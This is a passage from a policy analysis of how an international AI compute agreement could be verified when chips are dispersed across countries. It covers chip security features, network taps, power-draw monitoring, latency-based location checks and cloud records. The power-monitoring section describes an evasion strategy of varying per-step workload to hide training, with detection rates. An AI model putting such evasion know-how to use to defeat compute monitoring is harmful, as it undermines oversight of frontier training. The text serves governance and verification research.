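Large data centers are vulnerable to attack. According to Brookings, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. The strikes cut power and set off fire suppression systems, and the water caused further damage. A coalition of major powers could do at least as much damage.

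Whether it would be willing to is less certain. MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as precedents, but these precedents are mixed. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Iran has faced sabotage and, in 2025, Israeli and American airstrikes. Sanctions alone may not stop a determined government, and force risks a wider war.

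Dispersal could also make the major powers more reluctant to act against a host state. Brookings warns that host states may gain leverage over the United States if the American AI industry comes to depend on facilities abroad. Sanctions against such a host would hurt the American companies that had built there, and a military strike might destroy their property.

The draft's Executive Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a collective response against a close partner. The draft would let the other country act alone and have the council review its action afterward, but that could turn a dispute about one data center into a confrontation between the two powers.

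### Waiting and resisting

Scher and colleagues argue that delay will make all of this harder, because more hardware will spread and become difficult to track, and the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain may loosen. They think large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet, but that states may build them as they recognize AI's strategic importance.

The growing American share of the world's compute doesn't refute this argument because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Delay does help in one way, by giving engineers time to develop better monitoring tools.

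Many governments have reasons not to wait for an agreement, or to resist one. They want data centers at home, and Brookings notes that some offer subsidies, abundant energy and quick permits to attract them. MIRI's approach may encourage them to build sooner, because if the coalition is most eager to recruit countries with many chips, a government can improve its bargaining position by acquiring chips before negotiations begin.

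Rules written by powerful countries can also favor their own companies. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reported that the new US licensing requirements could raise the cost of Thai data centers and give US cloud companies an advantage over other operators. An agreement that had smaller countries use supervised clusters elsewhere could meet the same objection.

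Those countries would also have little say in the rules. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China may remain the only members of the Executive Council. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore their suggestions and adopt its own amendments without their consent.

Scher and colleagues accept that countries with substantial economic or military resources will join only if it serves their interests, and they leave open which of these countries might get seats on the council. A seat would give a major host state a reason to join. But the council works by consensus, so each new council member could also block a challenge inspection.

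## Can dispersed chips be verified where they stand?

Monitoring equipment could keep a continuous record of what a data center's chips do between inspections, so inspectors would need to visit less often. The host state would still have to let the equipment in and not tamper with it, but it wouldn't have to agree to every check.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical options: security features built into AI chips, devices that copy data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. These mostly check sites the verifier already knows about, so they do little to help find hidden clusters.

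### Features built into the chips

The first option relies on secure boot, a feature that restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, confirming which code and data produced a model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let a verifier test a model without seeing it. Both sides would agree on a test program, and the hardware would run it on encrypted data and output only the result.

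These features could show exactly what a chip did, while the other two options rely on inferring it from outside. Chips could also block forbidden work, which would make hidden clusters much less useful. But whoever controlled that function might be able to shut down a rival's data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Nvidia, Google and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist a capable state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. States may also suspect a rival's manufacturers of hiding weaknesses in the chips. Flaws in finished hardware usually can't be fixed, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) concludes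 that today's commercial GPUs, the chips most used for AI, have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use.

### Copying the traffic

A network tap records a sample of the data that chips or servers exchange, so a verifier can check whether the traffic matches the declared work. Operators could add some taps to existing clusters, and states could jointly design the taps so that neither side had to trust the other's chips.

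The most informative taps would be the hardest to install. Some connections between chips are so tightly integrated that tapping them would require redesigning the surrounding hardware. Taps farther from the chips would capture less. Encrypted traffic is also useless to the verifier unless the operator shares the key.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping only the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. Their device would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves. The operator would keep the original data, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. The verifier could later pick some at random and have a secure facility check the data behind them. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 checks would probably find at least one:

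1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 96%

As with sampling chips from a register, the number of checks doesn't grow with the total. The operator could still run a secret job, but would have trouble getting the results out. The site would need physical monitoring too, because somebody could add a hidden cable or walk out with a model on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for existing data centers with 100,000 or more chips, but have not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

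### Measuring the power

Power sensors can reveal undeclared work, because a cluster that draws much more power than its declared jobs need may be running something else. Sensors can be added to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues say that keeping the margin of error small might require one on every chip. The verifier would also need trusted chips to rerun random parts of the declared work, since a power reading doesn't prove that a declaration is true. It is still hard to predict how much power a job should use and to prevent operators from faking results that pass the rerun.

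Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip. From this they could tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models their classifier had not seen before.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) later tested a monitor that learns only from permitted work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which the experimenters alternated forbidden training with declared inference, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip. At the same rate, however, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine signals from many chips.

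The monitor also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore probably need to supervise the recording in each data center, which again raises the problem of access.

A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating pattern in power use that appears when many chips train a model in sync. In simulations, their method caught at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide. The only evasion strategy that worked was to drastically vary the amount of work in each training step. This hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs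 over a full day. In small-scale tests, the strategy also required roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

Detecting training is more useful for verifying a pause than a cap. If a developer split a run between buildings in different countries, each building's meter would show training, but to verify a cap, somebody would also have to work out that the buildings were training the same model.

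### How soon could this work?

Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that it will take two to five years to develop chip-based mechanisms that could withstand capable states. Until then, they think the only feasible option is to physically consolidate the chips and give inspectors ongoing access to them. They add that remote checks may fail if nobody knows where the chips are, because an owner could decline to update the chips' software.

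*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could not verify rules on data center computation today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach would need special verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides had checked and could trust to analyze confidential information. The paper deliberately assumes that developers will be able to split training among small, distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, so its conclusion doesn't depend on chips staying concentrated.

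A third estimate covers cryptographic proofs, which would let a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specialized verification chips. They estimate the proofs would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Their design does not yet cover training across several data centers, a serious gap if chips are dispersed.

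These estimates are for research and development, and installation in many countries could take longer. The successful tests in 2026 used individual chips or simulations. No one has yet shown that a complete system can withstand a government determined to defeat it.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are closer to practical use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark" server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

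maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server's message within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers from that server. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can't seem closer than it is. But the method can't distinguish between nearby locations. A chip in Singapore would look much like one just across the border in Malaysia, which would matter if only one of the two countries had joined the agreement.

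The server also has to verify which chip is answering. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key that identifies it. Another device could then use the key to answer from the approved location. The paper proposes identifying chips by small physical differences instead, and this method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

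The Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that researchers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, and it supports making such checks mandatory. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It finds that a system of these checks would be affordable and would produce useful leads on smuggling, but it also finds significant shortcomings and recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads.

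The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress has been considering, would impose a requirement of this kind. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

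In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips, such as timed signals or periodic audits. Rehman (2026) examines this version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and objects that "periodic" audits may be predictable, giving owners time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

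Host states may worry that such a law would let the US government switch off their chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's fact sheet, says the bill forbids kill switches. But the text it quotes says only that the bill does not *require* them. This wording may not reassure a government planning to spend billions on American hardware.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think governments could implement checks on the location, user and use of exported chips in about a year, and that these checks could also help monitor future international agreements. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US Commerce Department run the checks. An international agreement would probably need a different operator, because China is unlikely to trust such a party to monitor chips in the United States.

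### Using cloud companies' records

Cloud companies could provide another way to monitor chips in many countries. Only about a dozen companies own data centers capable of frontier training, according to researchers quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025). Companies that rent out compute already collect data on their customers' chip use and network traffic. Governments could pool these records to detect a customer who split a training run among several providers.

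*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced about 78 percent of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. A verifier could therefore learn a lot from a few corporate headquarters, even if the chips were in dozens of countries.

Unless an agreement required a host state to allow reporting, its law might forbid a company from sending records abroad, especially if the company's customers included the host's own military. Koopmanschap and Barten did not assess legal and sovereignty problems, but they acknowledge that these may stop verification before technical limits do.

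Government-owned clusters are harder still to verify, because the government would be reporting on itself. Coverage of private projects would also be incomplete. Richardson and colleagues could attribute only about half of data center investment outside the United States to American operators, so reports from American cloud companies alone could leave large gaps.

Trust is a problem even where American companies own the chips. China would not want to rely on Microsoft or Google to report violations by the United States, particularly since both develop AI models themselves. Host states might also fear that American intelligence agencies would obtain the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests using chips' existing counters for domestic regulation where providers cooperate, but sealed monitoring processors for international verification.

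Company records would be more convincing if the verifier could compare them with data the company didn't control. If a provider reported that a cluster had only served existing models all month, an independent power meter could show whether the cluster had also been used to train models.

### Could host states help?

Host states could supply some of that independent evidence. If American companies trained models in Australia or France, for example, the host government could watch for violations and cut off the electricity if it found one. Dispersal would then give smaller countries some leverage over a dominant power that broke an agreement.

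This argument appears mainly in online forum discussions and has very little evidence behind it. One objection raised there is that host countries may get the benefits of a foreign facility only by giving up control over it, as with Pine Gap, a joint US-Australian intelligence base near Alice Springs. Similarly, a government might host a huge data center and still know little about what it was computing.

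Host governments could learn more about a data center's activity, without relying on its operator, by requiring a power meter on its grid connection. Kimpson and colleagues' results suggest that the meter's readings might be enough to detect training, if the method works as well outside simulations.

Host countries' limited leverage is a bigger problem. The United States has most of the world's AI compute on its own territory, so it could break an agreement without using foreign data centers. Hosts would see nothing unusual, and cutting off American chips abroad would slow the prohibited project only if it needed them. For now, dispersal probably gives hosts more leverage over American companies' profits than over frontier training.

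A host government could also block inspectors or seize the chips, perhaps over a dispute unrelated to AI. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a large seized cluster could exceed their draft's training limit within hours once it was running. Kill switches would make seizure less attractive, but hosts fear such switches in American chips.

### The hazards of concentration

Keeping chips in fewer places would avoid some of these problems. Inspectors would have fewer sites to watch, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. But if all the large clusters were in one or two countries, everyone else would depend on those countries to follow the rules and share the benefits.

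Countries with a large share of the chips could also break out of an agreement faster. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limit training runs to 10^27 FLOP. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, a state with a million H100-equivalents could finish a run of that size in about 12 days. If ten states had 100,000 each, any one of them would need about 117 days. The other nine would have nearly four months to notice and respond, although there would be ten states to watch instead of one.

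Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralize information and power. They recommend limiting it to large-scale compute and protecting confidential data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse centralized AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian purposes. They argue that the current race is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it.

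That is an argument for having an agreement, but it doesn't show that the chips should be in only a few countries. Consolidation within each country, as in Article V of their draft, would make inspections easier without requiring smaller states to give up their chips. But a state with many chips could still break out quickly. Scher and colleagues say that dismantling existing chips and their supply chain might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using today's AI.
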